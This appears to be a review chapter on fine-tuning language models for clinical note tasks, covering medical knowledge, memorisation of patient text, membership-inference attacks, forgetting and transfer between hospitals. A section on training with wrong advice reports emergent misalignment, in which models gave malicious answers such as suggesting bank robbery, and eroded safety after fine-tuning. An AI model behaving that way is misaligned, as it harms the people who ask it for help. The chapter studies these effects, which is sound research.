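The untrained model got 32 codes right (4.0 percent) and the fine-tuned model got 118 (14.8 percent). All 799 terms were in the training data, but the fine-tuned model still got 85 percent of the codes wrong after training on each one 15 times.

To measure the model's prior knowledge, the researchers prompted it for each term's code 50 times before fine-tuning, with some randomness in its answers. Terms it got right sometimes, but less than 20 percent of the time, improved the most. Terms it never got right improved only a little, and those it got right at least half the time had little room to improve. The paper concludes that terms in a "reactive middle" show both the largest gains and the largest losses.

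The evidence for the gains is better than the evidence for the losses. Another of the paper's measures counts how many of the three parts of a code the untrained model got right. A term can be lost only if the model had the whole code right before training, so on this measure every loss has to fall among the fully known terms. Repeated questioning gives a fairer comparison, and the few losses it showed were among medium and strongly known terms.

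The pattern of gains fits the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which training on questions that PaLM 2-S answered correctly only some of the time gave the highest test accuracy (43.6 percent). Training on highly known questions gave 40.5 percent, and training on unknown ones gave 37.5 percent. Fine-tuning seems to be better at making recall of partly accessible facts reliable than at adding missing facts. Longer training can still add new codes. The phenotype paper cites earlier work in which 99 epochs gave near-perfect recall with no sign of damage.

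### From a coding catalogue to real diagnoses

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger German study that got much better results with diagnosis codes. The researchers turned public coding catalogues, which contain no patient data, into 518,116 questions and answers. The largest source was an index that links 13,600 descriptions of tumours to 809 ICD-10 codes. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and tested them on 2,024 short diagnoses that staff at the Mainz cancer centre had typed in 2023 and 2024.

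Exact accuracy was between 1.4 and 24 percent before fine-tuning and between 41 and 58 percent afterwards. The researchers reported unreadable answers separately and calculated accuracy from the readable ones only, which separates learning the format from learning the codes. The table shows three of the eight models before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Unreadable answers (%) | Exact code right (%) | First three characters right (%) |
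|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 38.1 → 0.0 | 1.4 → 40.6 | 31.5 → 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.2 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 45.1 | 48.5 → 77.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.6 → 0.0 | 23.8 → 57.5 | 74.4 → 83.3 |

Llama 3.3 had almost no trouble with the format before fine-tuning, so its 34-point gain must have come from knowing more codes or recalling them more reliably. Adding five random examples to the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned changed accuracy by −1.2 to +4.3 points. Such examples show the format but rarely contain the code a question needs. Only 9.7 percent of the test diagnoses matched a catalogue entry word for word, too few to explain the gains, so the models had learned to match codes to wordings they had not seen.

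Lenz and colleagues also estimated the highest possible score. Two reviewers read 100 of the diagnoses and, after discussion and advice from a specialist, judged that the text was enough to determine the exact code in 70 of them (95 percent interval 60 to 79). "Renal tumour of the right kidney", for example, could fit three codes because it doesn't say whether the tumour is malignant. The best model's 57.5 percent should therefore be compared with about 70 percent rather than 100.

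A model could exceed the 70 percent limit by guessing. Kidney tumours recorded at a cancer centre are mostly malignant, so a model that always chose the malignant code would often be right. The reported scores may also be too high, because the researchers chose each model's training epoch by its accuracy on the test diagnoses. This effect is probably small, since most of the improvement came in the first epoch.

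Repetition may explain why these models learned codes so much better than the phenotype model did. Each ICD-10 code had about 17 descriptions, each phrased at least 12 ways, or roughly 200 examples per code in every epoch. Lenz and colleagues also tested the models on a second coding system, for tumour locations, which had about 33 examples per code, while the phenotype codes had five each. Both studies tested the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, which scored 45 percent on the ICD-10 codes, 27 percent on the tumour locations and 15 percent on the phenotype codes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tests differ in other ways and the models probably knew ICD-10 better from the start.

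Lenz and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which absorbed almost no new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Repetition might also explain the difference, or the models may have partly known many of the codes. In any case, a team can't assume that freezing the feed-forward layers will prevent a model from learning new facts. The German tests covered only coding and recognising tumours, so they can't show whether other medical knowledge suffered.

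### Why emrQA could not reveal missing knowledge

A dataset that takes medical expertise to create may not require any from the model. emrQA, the collection of template questions that Rawat and colleagues re-split, is an example. Its creators estimated that 39 percent of its questions needed medical knowledge. In *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020) examined the dataset's two largest parts, which cover medication and the relations between problems, tests and treatments. In samples of 50 questions from each part, 96 and 100 percent of the answers, respectively, repeated the key phrase of the question. To answer "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?", a model only had to find the line containing "Flagyl". The researchers also read 100 of a model's mistakes and judged that missing medical knowledge might explain two of them.

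The templates also made the more than one million questions repetitive. Training on 20 percent of the medication questions or 5 percent of the relation questions gave about the same score as training on all of them. This is weak evidence that small datasets are enough, because 5 percent of the relation training questions is still roughly 30,000, and the researchers sampled questions from every training note rather than using fewer notes.

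Such a test can't reveal missing knowledge because models with and without the knowledge would score nearly the same. To tell such models apart, Yue and colleagues replaced terms in the relation questions with synonyms, so that a question might ask about metronidazole when the note said Flagyl. On these questions, giving the model access to a medical knowledge base raised its F1 by about five points.

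Medical experts also wrote 50 new questions about MIMIC-III notes. The model's F1 was 94.9 percent on the original relation test and 53.3 percent on the new questions. Of the new questions, it scored 71.6 on those that followed the old templates, 57.3 on paraphrases and 35.4 on questions of a new kind. The notes were also different, and only 17 questions were of a new kind, so the drop can't be attributed to missing knowledge alone. But it does show that the original score was a poor guide to how the model would do on questions doctors might ask.

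The same problem could affect the 500-note example. Suppose that 24 of the 30 positive test notes call the patient's problem a side effect and the other six, like the ramipril note, leave the reader to connect it to the drug. A model with no knowledge of drugs could find the 24 and miss the six, for a recall of 80 percent. A model that knows pharmacology but misses six notes for unrelated reasons would have the same recall.

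### Pretraining on clinical text

If pretraining has to supply the medical facts, a model pretrained on clinical notes should have an advantage. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The team pretrained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on web text and 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own records, then fine-tuned them to predict five things from a note: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. The test notes came from 2024, after all the training data.

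The table gives the mean AUROC over the five tasks. AUROC is the AUC measure from the tumour study, shown here as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

| Model | Weights | Use | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Prompted | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 72.4 |
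| GPT-4o | Not published | Prompted | 59.5 |

The comparison between Lang1 and Llama 3.2 is the fairest because both have a billion weights and were fine-tuned on the same labels. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models might do better.

Clinical pretraining did not replace labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 without fine-tuning at many points during its pretraining. Its predictions on these tasks stayed close to chance throughout, while its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose. Finding a side effect in a note is closer to reading comprehension than to forecasting a readmission, so pretraining alone may help more with the 500-note example than it did with these tasks.

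Pretraining on hospital notes made each label more useful. With only 100 labelled notes, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a version of Llama 3.2 with extra pretraining on biomedical text. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew, but Lang1 stayed ahead up to 362,259 notes. Biomedical text was evidently a poor substitute for hospital notes in pretraining.

Lang1 may not have gained medical knowledge in the usual sense from those notes. It learned from the hospital where it was later tested, so it could have picked up local wording that goes with long stays or refused claims. Some of its advantage does carry over to other hospitals, since it also beat Llama 3.2 at predicting readmission in the Boston MIMIC-III records. Prompted DeepSeek R1 came close to Lang1 only at predicting death in hospital, scoring 94.2 percent against 95.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports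 already describe the signs of approaching death. Insurers' decisions are much rarer in public text.

Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, compared MeLLaMA, a clinical model with 13 billion weights, with Llama 2, the general model it was built from. For 280 frequent words and word pieces in plans for care after surgery, they measured how much clinical training had changed the probability of each. Headings for clinical decisions, reporting verbs and cautious phrases became more probable. Diagnoses and the roots of medical words hardly changed on average, which suggests that Llama 2 already used core medical terms much as MeLLaMA did. However, increases and decreases could have cancelled out in the average, and word probabilities are only indirect evidence of factual knowledge.

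A newer general model can also be better than an older clinical one. Qwen3, a general model with 30 billion weights, beat MeLLaMA on all six of Ronaghi and colleagues' tasks, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.54 on MedNLI, and general models also did better than clinical ones on messages from patients with HIV. These results suggest that a hospital choosing between existing models should test a strong general one before assuming that an older medical model is better. They don't show that clinical pretraining is useless, because Qwen3 is larger and more recent than MeLLaMA.

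### Questions that separate a missing fact from a missing convention

If each of the 105 positive training notes in the example involved a different drug and side effect, the model would see each pair only once per epoch. The coding studies suggest that a model needs far more repetition than this to learn a fact it did not learn at all in pretraining.

Pretraining tends to cover facts that people write about often. Before fine-tuning, the phenotype model gave the correct codes for 4.0 percent of the terms in neurology notes but only 0.5 percent of the whole list. The cough caused by ACE inhibitors is in every pharmacology textbook, so it almost certainly appears many times in a current model's training data. Pretraining is least likely to cover rare effects, drugs approved after the training data ends, arbitrary codes, and abbreviations that only one hospital uses. A team can put these facts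 in the prompt or look them up in a drug database when the note is processed, which avoids the risks of teaching them by fine-tuning.

The team can find out which gap it faces by asking several versions of the same question:

| Test on the ramipril note | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Can ramipril cause a dry cough?" without the note | Wrong answer | The model lacks the fact |
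| Add "Ramipril often causes a dry cough" to the note | Answer changes from no to yes | The model lacked the fact or failed to use it |
| Add "Count side effects the doctor did not recognise" to the prompt | Answer changes from no to yes | The model lacked the local definition |
| Replace ramipril with metformin, which is not known for causing cough | Answer stays yes | The model relies on the word "cough" |

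An added sentence can change an answer just by drawing attention to the drug. The team could measure this effect by adding a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Ramipril lowers blood pressure", to another copy of the note. Encoder classifiers can't answer the direct question, but the team can still test them with edited notes.

The direct question would also help to interpret the Manitoba result, in which a language model ranked heart failure and kidney problems above amlodipine as causes of swelling. The model may have learned that amlodipine can cause swelling but ranked the other causes as more likely, which is often reasonable. In that case, fine-tuning on more notes might teach it how much weight the annotators give to drugs, but it would do little if the model lacked the fact.

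To test whether the model's medical knowledge comes from pretraining or from the training notes, the developers could put every note about ACE inhibitors in the test set. If the model finds these drugs' side effects as often as those of other drugs, it can't have learned them from the labelled notes. The developers could also ask the model about 40 drug–effect pairs before and after fine-tuning, with half the pairs false so that always answering yes would score no better than chance. If fine-tuning turned eight correct answers wrong and only one wrong answer correct, the change would be unlikely to be chance (p = 0.04), and the developers would have a reason to stop training earlier or try self-distillation.

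The ordinary test set is too small for this purpose. If only six of its notes depend on a drug fact and the model misses all six, the Wilson interval for its true success rate on such notes still runs from 0 to 39 percent. The team could find more real notes by searching the hospital's records for patients who stopped a drug soon after a new symptom, much as the Manitoba team searched pharmacy records. This would be better than asking clinicians to write new notes, because experience with MedNLI suggests that notes written to order carry their writers' habits.

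## Experiments on memorised text and changes outside the task

Fine-tuning on a few hundred notes adds few medical facts to a model, but it can make the model memorise passages of the notes and change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. The 100 test notes in the 500-note example would not detect either change, because they only measure how often the model is right about side effects.

### How a model comes to store a passage

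A decoder trained to write notes lowers its loss by making each next word more probable. On the first pass through the data, the loss falls mainly because the decoder learns patterns that many notes share. Later passes repeat the same text, so the decoder can also lower its loss by learning one patient's exact wording. Over ten epochs, each passage contributes to the weight updates ten times, and a paragraph that clinicians copied into 14 notes about one patient contributes 140 times.

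The risk depends on which words the loss includes. A classifier trained to answer yes or no gets one label per note, so training gives little direct reward for storing the text. The experiments below mostly tested models that write text, so their figures probably overstate the risk for the 500-note example.

*FictionalQA* (2025) used invented documents that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. At first, the fine-tuned models reproduced almost none of each document's last 50 tokens, but they reproduced more with each epoch. This never happened with invented documents left out of training. In *Fragments to Facts* (2025), Llama 3 (eight billion weights) also memorised more from conversations between doctors and patients after ten epochs than after one.

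### Ways to measure memorisation

The most direct test is to give the model the start of a training note and compare its continuation with the real one. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, count a passage as memorised if at least 30 tokens in a row match, or 50 under a stricter rule. Exact matching can miss leaks. In an example from Savine's *AI Safety* (2024), a model wrote "maternal use of nimesulide" where the original had "maternal nimesulide use". The output scored 54 percent although it revealed the same information.

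Membership inference tests whether someone who already has a record can tell that it was in the training set. This can be sensitive in itself, for example if every patient in the set had a psychiatric diagnosis. The simplest attack guesses that a text was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. A stronger version compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

ratio = probability of the text under the original model / probability under the fine-tuned model

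A low ratio means that fine-tuning made the text much more probable, so the attacker guesses that it was in the training set. Without the comparison, the attacker could mistake ordinary, predictable sentences for memorised ones.

Developers can also measure the gap between the average loss on training text and on held-out text. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) did this for Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records, in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. The average loss was 1.96 on 10,000 training examples and 2.22 on 10,000 held-out ones. An attack that used loss to guess whether an example was in the training data did little better than chance (AUC 0.54), because losses vary so much between examples that the two groups overlap almost completely. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the held-out examples as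 training data, it correctly flagged 1.5 percent of the training examples.

### Hospital records from Yale

Li and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on hospital records. They used LoRA to fine-tune two eight-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses, training them on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They did not de-identify the records, because they wanted to see what a model might store. The table gives the percentage of training records for which Llama 3 produced at least 30 matching tokens.

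| Tokens of the record in the prompt | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 7.24 |
| After fine-tuning | 2.29 | 3.89 | 17.26 | 23.82 | 28.17 |

The original model is unlikely to have seen these private records, so its matches probably come from text that is predictable from the prompt, such as standard wording. The difference between the rows, about 2 points with a short prompt and 21 with the longest, is a better measure of memorisation. An outsider is more likely to have a short extract, since anyone holding 500 tokens of a record already knows a lot about the patient.

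Early stopping did not prevent the other model, Med-Llama-3, from memorising some patients' text. The share of matching records had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch. Validation loss kept improving until the seventh epoch, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked, so a developer would normally choose that version. By then, 7.5 percent of records matched. By the tenth epoch, accuracy had fallen and 11.6 percent matched.

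Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifying details, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Some of the dates and ages may be lucky guesses. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, though 23 of these were only the patient's gender, which is easy to guess. They also found 98 sensitive details of kinds that de-identification does not usually cover, such as a history of substance use or a relative's role in the patient's care.

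Memorised text also survives further training. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a model with extra pretraining on medical text, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. They report that up to 87 percent of the memorised content remained, counting the passages that both versions recalled as a share of those that either recalled. As a share of the passages recalled before fine-tuning, 59 to 93 percent remained, depending on the source of the text and the length of the prompt. A hospital therefore can't rely on training a model for another task to erase text it has already memorised.

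The researchers divide memorisation into three types. Beneficial memorisation is accurate recall of medical content, such as drug instructions and guidelines. Uninformative memorisation is the repetition of standard wording. Harmful memorisation covers patients' details and quirks of a dataset, such as the specific wrong options in an exam question. The first two types can be hard to tell apart in an overall memorisation rate. Of 400 memorised passages the team sampled from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer. Even accurate recall is weak evidence of usable knowledge, because a model may repeat a sentence about a drug without being able to apply it to a patient.

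### About 3,000 drug-safety events

Savine's dataset is closer in size and subject to the 500-note example. It contains about 3,000 descriptions of drug side effects from published medical literature, each about 25 words long. After three epochs of LoRA training on Llama 2 (seven billion weights), membership inference against the original model had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.83.

The result depended on which matrices LoRA adapted. The smallest possible adapter gave 0.80 on the attention layers' "value" matrices and 0.68 on their "query" matrices. Larger adapters memorised more, up to a rank of about 50. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the attention layers absorbed hardly any new facts. Training only these layers may protect a model's old knowledge, but it does not keep the training text private.

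Savine also replaced some of the events with copies of a single event and gave the model the first half of that event. With 16 copies, the model completed the text word for word when sampling nearly always picked the most probable token. With more random sampling, only 20 percent of the ending matched. Copied paragraphs in hospital notes could be memorised in the same way.

Published attack success rates are a poor guide to any particular project. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), the simple loss attack identified 27 percent of the training examples in one medical dataset and 4 percent in another, with the same model and the same 1 percent false positive rate. Small datasets may be more vulnerable to these attacks. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that attacks on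 image classifiers became steadily more successful as the number of training examples per category fell, but this trend may not hold for clinical text.

### Sharing a fine-tuned model

A hospital that publishes its model's weights gives outsiders the token probabilities that these attacks need. If it publishes a LoRA file for a public base model, attackers can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Removing names from the notes before training lowers the potential harm, but the Yale results show that some sensitive details get through.

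Differentially private training mathematically guarantees that no single note can change the final model by more than a chosen amount. At each step, the software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, adds the gradients together and mixes in random noise. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the reduction tends to be greater for small datasets because hiding one note among 350 takes more noise than hiding one among 100,000. A simpler option is to keep the weights inside the hospital and let users see only the model's yes-or-no answer. Some groups train on synthetic notes so that they can share the model.

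The developers in the 500-note example can check their model for leakage by comparing its loss on the 350 training notes with its loss on the 100 test notes. With so few notes, the AUC from this comparison has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so the check would detect a leak as strong as Savine's but not one as weak as Llemr's.

### Training for one epoch

DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 to turn a therapist's rough notes into a draft progress note at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. They removed names and ages from 973 past notes and trained the model on 80 percent of them. They stopped after one epoch to limit memorisation and protect privacy, but acknowledge that three epochs, a common recommendation, might have produced a better model.

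The weaker model was still useful in a pilot with ten therapists. Reviewers scored its edited drafts higher than handwritten notes for clarity, completeness, relevance and organisation, although the team found no significant time saving. DiMaio and colleagues do not report how much training for only one epoch reduced memorisation or quality. The number of epochs is also only a rough guide to memorisation. The Yale team needed seven epochs to reach their best accuracy partly because they used a very low learning rate, and a model trained at a higher rate could memorise as much text in fewer epochs.

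Training for only one epoch does not stop a model from memorising text that appears in many notes. The same team pretrained Llama 2 further on 25,164 older notes for one epoch. The resulting models often added "All appropriate COVID-19 precautions taken" to their drafts when the therapist had written nothing about precautions. In a medical record this is a false statement about care, although Li and colleagues would class such a stock phrase as uninformative.

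### Loss of other abilities

The extra pretraining also made Llama 2 ignore instructions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the loss of related facts described earlier is another form of it. To test for forgetting, they repeat the original model's general tests after fine-tuning.

Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, trained Qwen3 (eight billion weights) on about 18,000 constructed cases in which a detail such as an allergy may rule out the usual drug. They then repeated the training with an equal number of general examples mixed in, a method known as replay.

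| Training data | Treatment decisions (%) | Following instructions (%) | Average of six general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
| Treatment cases | 70.9 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Treatment cases and general examples | 70.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

Replay recovered most of the lost ability and lowered the score on treatment decisions by less than a point. In *MeditronFO* (2026), scores on the same instruction-following test fell by 5.5 to 31.4 points in five models after medical fine-tuning. LoRA does not reliably prevent these losses. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained models on official clinical guidelines, and their average score on five other tests fell by 6.0 points with LoRA and 1.9 with full fine-tuning.

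*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found no such loss after further pretraining of German clinical models, and some scores rose slightly. Its general tests covered knowledge, science, mathematics and story completion, but not the ability to follow instructions, which fell sharply in the other studies. One test in *MeditronFO* accepted only answers in a fixed form of words, so a model could raise its score by learning that wording without giving better answers.

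Safety tests also need repeating after fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), harmless training data on mathematics, film-review sentiment and code made Llama 2 and Mistral more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning had no significant overall benefit to safety, with one family of medical models becoming safer and three others less safe. Changes outside the task matter most if staff will also use the model as a general assistant. A model that only sorts notes into yes and no can lose much of its mathematical ability without harm.

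### Training on wrong health advice

Training on bad answers can cause surprising changes outside the task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and did the same for other subjects such as law and car repair. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated or loosely related questions.

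The copies trained on wrong answers often gave malicious, illegal or unethical answers. One trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. Copies trained on correct answers to the same questions did not misbehave in this way, so the wrong answers were the cause, not fine-tuning itself or the subject of health.

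About a quarter of the 44 questions concerned health, so some of the health model's bad answers may only have repeated what it had learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) removed test questions that shared a subject with the training data and checked separately whether a model had simply become less capable. The misbehaviour remained across eight open models and 13 datasets, but was close to zero in models trained on good answers to the same prompts. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

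Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misbehaviour inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the method Mu and Chen used on clinical encoders. Training on wrong answers strengthened a feature they interpret as a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. For the model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour.

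These datasets held thousands of deliberately wrong answers. They are a warning about careless or corrupted data, such as thousands of unchecked machine-written answers, but weak evidence about ordinary annotation of notes by clinicians. If 10 percent of the labels in the 500-note example were wrong, the model would see about 35 wrong one-word answers, none of them harmful advice to a patient.

### What a few hundred examples might do

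A few hundred training examples can be enough to make a model give harmful answers outside the task if all of them are bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model with seven billion weights on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were then harmful. A random 5 percent of the examples, or 295, had roughly the same effect. Using 1 percent, or 59, had little effect unless the researchers chose the most influential examples and repeated them many times. They did not test health advice, and it remains unclear how many wrong answers a set of 350 mostly correct examples could contain before the model's behaviour changed.

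There is also little direct evidence on how much general ability a model would lose from fine-tuning on 350 notes. Cho and colleagues trained for about 6,700 steps, compared with 132 for three epochs in the example, which suggests that the example model would lose less ability. But their learning rate was 0.000001, and a typical rate for full fine-tuning of a smaller model is 20 times higher. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights. The product is 0.0067 for their model and 0.0026 for the example, so the difference in lost ability may be smaller than the number of notes suggests.

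The set of 500 notes is smaller than the datasets in these studies, which makes the model more likely to memorise each note, but training on yes/no labels makes it less likely to store the text. An experiment could separate the two effects by training one model to classify 350 notes and another to write them, for the same number of steps, then running the same membership test on both.

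## Tests at other hospitals, in later periods and in use

A team can check a model for shortcuts, missing facts and memorised text at its own hospital, but it needs an external test to find out whether the model works elsewhere. The model usually scores lower on the external test, and the drop alone doesn't identify the cause because several things differ between hospitals.

### What changes between hospitals

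Clinicians at different hospitals use different abbreviations, brand names, stock phrases and templates. Their patients differ too. For example, many side effects at a cancer centre come from chemotherapy, which may be rare in the training data of a model trained on general wards. Hospitals also vary in the share of notes with a side effect and in the rules annotators use to decide what counts as one.

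The table shows what would happen to the scores of the model from the 500-note example in four constructed cases. In each case, the model moves to a hospital that differs from its own in only one respect.

| What differs at the new hospital | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 80 | 0.77 |
| Side effects appear in 12.2 percent of notes, not 30 | 49 | 80 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar abbreviations hide 6 of the 24 side effects it would have found | 69 | 60 | 0.64 |
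| Notes have no "Medication review" heading, which hides 11 of the 24 | 62 | 43 | 0.51 |
| Annotators count only side effects that the doctor named, so 8 positive notes become negative, 6 of which the model flags | 56 | 82 | 0.67 |

In the last case, the model gives each note the same answer as it would at the original hospital, but its F1 still falls by 10 points. In the case with rarer side effects, its error rates are unchanged and F1 falls by 16 points. A drop in F1 therefore doesn't prove that the model reads the new notes less well. Precision and recall are more informative, because rarer cases lower only precision, while unfamiliar wording mostly lowers recall. With 100 test notes, a drop of 10 points could also be due to chance.

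### What a few local notes recover

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested how well models transfer, in both directions, between American datasets and notes from Shaukat Khanum, a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. Six clinical experts labelled 200 of the network's notes, one per patient, and settled each label by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned four encoder models on American notes and separate copies of the same models on the Pakistani notes. In one task, the models marked every medical problem, test and treatment, the three kinds of concept in the 2010 i2b2 data. The table gives F1 scores.

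| Model | Trained and tested on American notes | Trained on American, tested on Pakistani | Trained and tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani, tested on American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The models trained on American notes scored 15 to 26 points lower in Pakistan. Training on local notes instead raised their scores by 12 to 20 points. In a second task, with nine labels for drugs and their side effects, scores fell by 16 to 19 points and local training raised them by 8 to 15. The American-trained GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical results on that task, to four decimal places on every measure, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The paper's summary gives the gain as 7.5 to 15 percent, which leaves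 out GatorTron's 20 points.

The local test used only 40 or 60 notes. The paper gives its share of the 200 notes as 20 percent in one place and 30 percent in another. The published confidence intervals are only 3 to 4 points wide, probably because they were calculated as if the thousands of labelled words were independent samples, although words in the same note share an author, a patient and a template.

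Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the losses to bias in training data from high-income countries. That may be part of the cause, but the models trained in Pakistan lost even more on American notes, between 19 and 36 points across the two tasks. The notes also differ in specialty, since one set comes from a cancer hospital and the other mostly from general and intensive care. The two teams of annotators used the same label names but may have applied them differently, for example by disagreeing about whether "severe" belongs to the concept "severe headache".

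Question answering scores fell more. Models trained on emrQA's template questions had a ROUGE-L score (word overlap) of 0.93 to 0.95 on American notes and 0.29 to 0.60 on Pakistani ones. Training on local data raised the score on Pakistani notes to between 0.79 and 0.90.

A model can score almost zero on a dataset with a new label scheme. Peng and colleagues trained decoder models on three of four datasets and tested them on the fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. They call this training multi-task instruction tuning, because one model learns several tasks from written instructions. The best model had an average F1 of 0.36 for finding concepts in the unseen dataset and 0.32 for linking them, while the comparison model scored about 0.02 on both. The paper describes the comparison model inconsistently. The methods section refers to models fine-tuned on a single dataset, but the results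 section refers to models "without instruction tuning", which could mean that they had no task training.

The change of hospital probably explains little of these low scores. Three of the four datasets contain notes from the same Boston hospital, but each dataset has its own labels, such as drug doses or the anatomy in a chest X-ray. The scoring also counted an answer as right only if its label and its first and last words matched exactly, so a model could have scored zero even if it found every headache mentioned in the notes.

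Training the models on a few examples from the held-out dataset gave results that support this reading. With five examples, the multi-task model's F1 for concepts rose to 0.74, and the comparison model, which had scored 0.02 without any, was only about 10 to 13 points behind. Five examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, but they can show it which labels to use and where a phrase should start and stop.

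With about 20 percent of the held-out dataset's training data, the multi-task models came within 0.005 of the F1 from training on all of it. For a dataset of 500 notes, that would be at most 100 notes. A hospital with a yes/no task shouldn't expect the same reduction in training notes, because such a task has only one label per note, while the 2018 n2c2 dataset, for instance, has about 166 labelled concepts per note.

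### Hospitals that share an annotation team

When the same people label the notes at both hospitals, different labelling rules are a much less likely cause of any drop in performance. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports this kind of test at two psychiatric hospitals in Colombia. The researchers developed the models on 1,642 notes from a hospital in Manizales, using 1,477 for training and 165 for validation. They then tested 11 fine-tuned models on 358 other notes from Manizales and on 309 from a larger hospital in Antioquia. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 over 97 symptoms and related concepts for some of these models.

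| Model | Weights | Manizales | Antioquia | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 × 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Aya | 35 billion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-small | 24 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-small, trained on synthetic text | 24 billion | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

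These losses are far smaller than those in Pakistan, especially for the larger models. Qwen's loss came mainly from recall, which fell from 76 to 58 percent, while precision fell from 89 to 82 percent. The constructed case with unfamiliar abbreviations has the same pattern. Pretraining probably exposed larger models to more ways of describing a symptom, so they depend less on the phrases in the Manizales notes.

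Some of the loss could come from the choice of annotated sections, which were partly different at the two hospitals. The Manizales notes included the history of the current illness, and the Antioquia notes included the sections on affect and perception. The losses might be larger in another Spanish-speaking country, where patients and doctors use other words for the same symptoms.

The version trained on synthetic text may solve the privacy problem, because the team can publish it without the risk of it reproducing a patient's notes. The researchers had a large Llama model write new clinical sentences around short phrases that annotators had marked in the Manizales notes. They had already checked these phrases by hand for identifying details and published them. The generated sentences often mentioned other, unlabelled symptoms, so the researchers labelled these with a program of hand-written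 patterns. This labelling raised the model's F1 on the Manizales test from 0.49 to 0.79. About 750 of the 1,223 synthetic documents were enough to reach nearly the same score. In Antioquia, the score of the model trained on synthetic text fell more than that of the same model trained on real notes, but it still did better there than three models trained on real notes.

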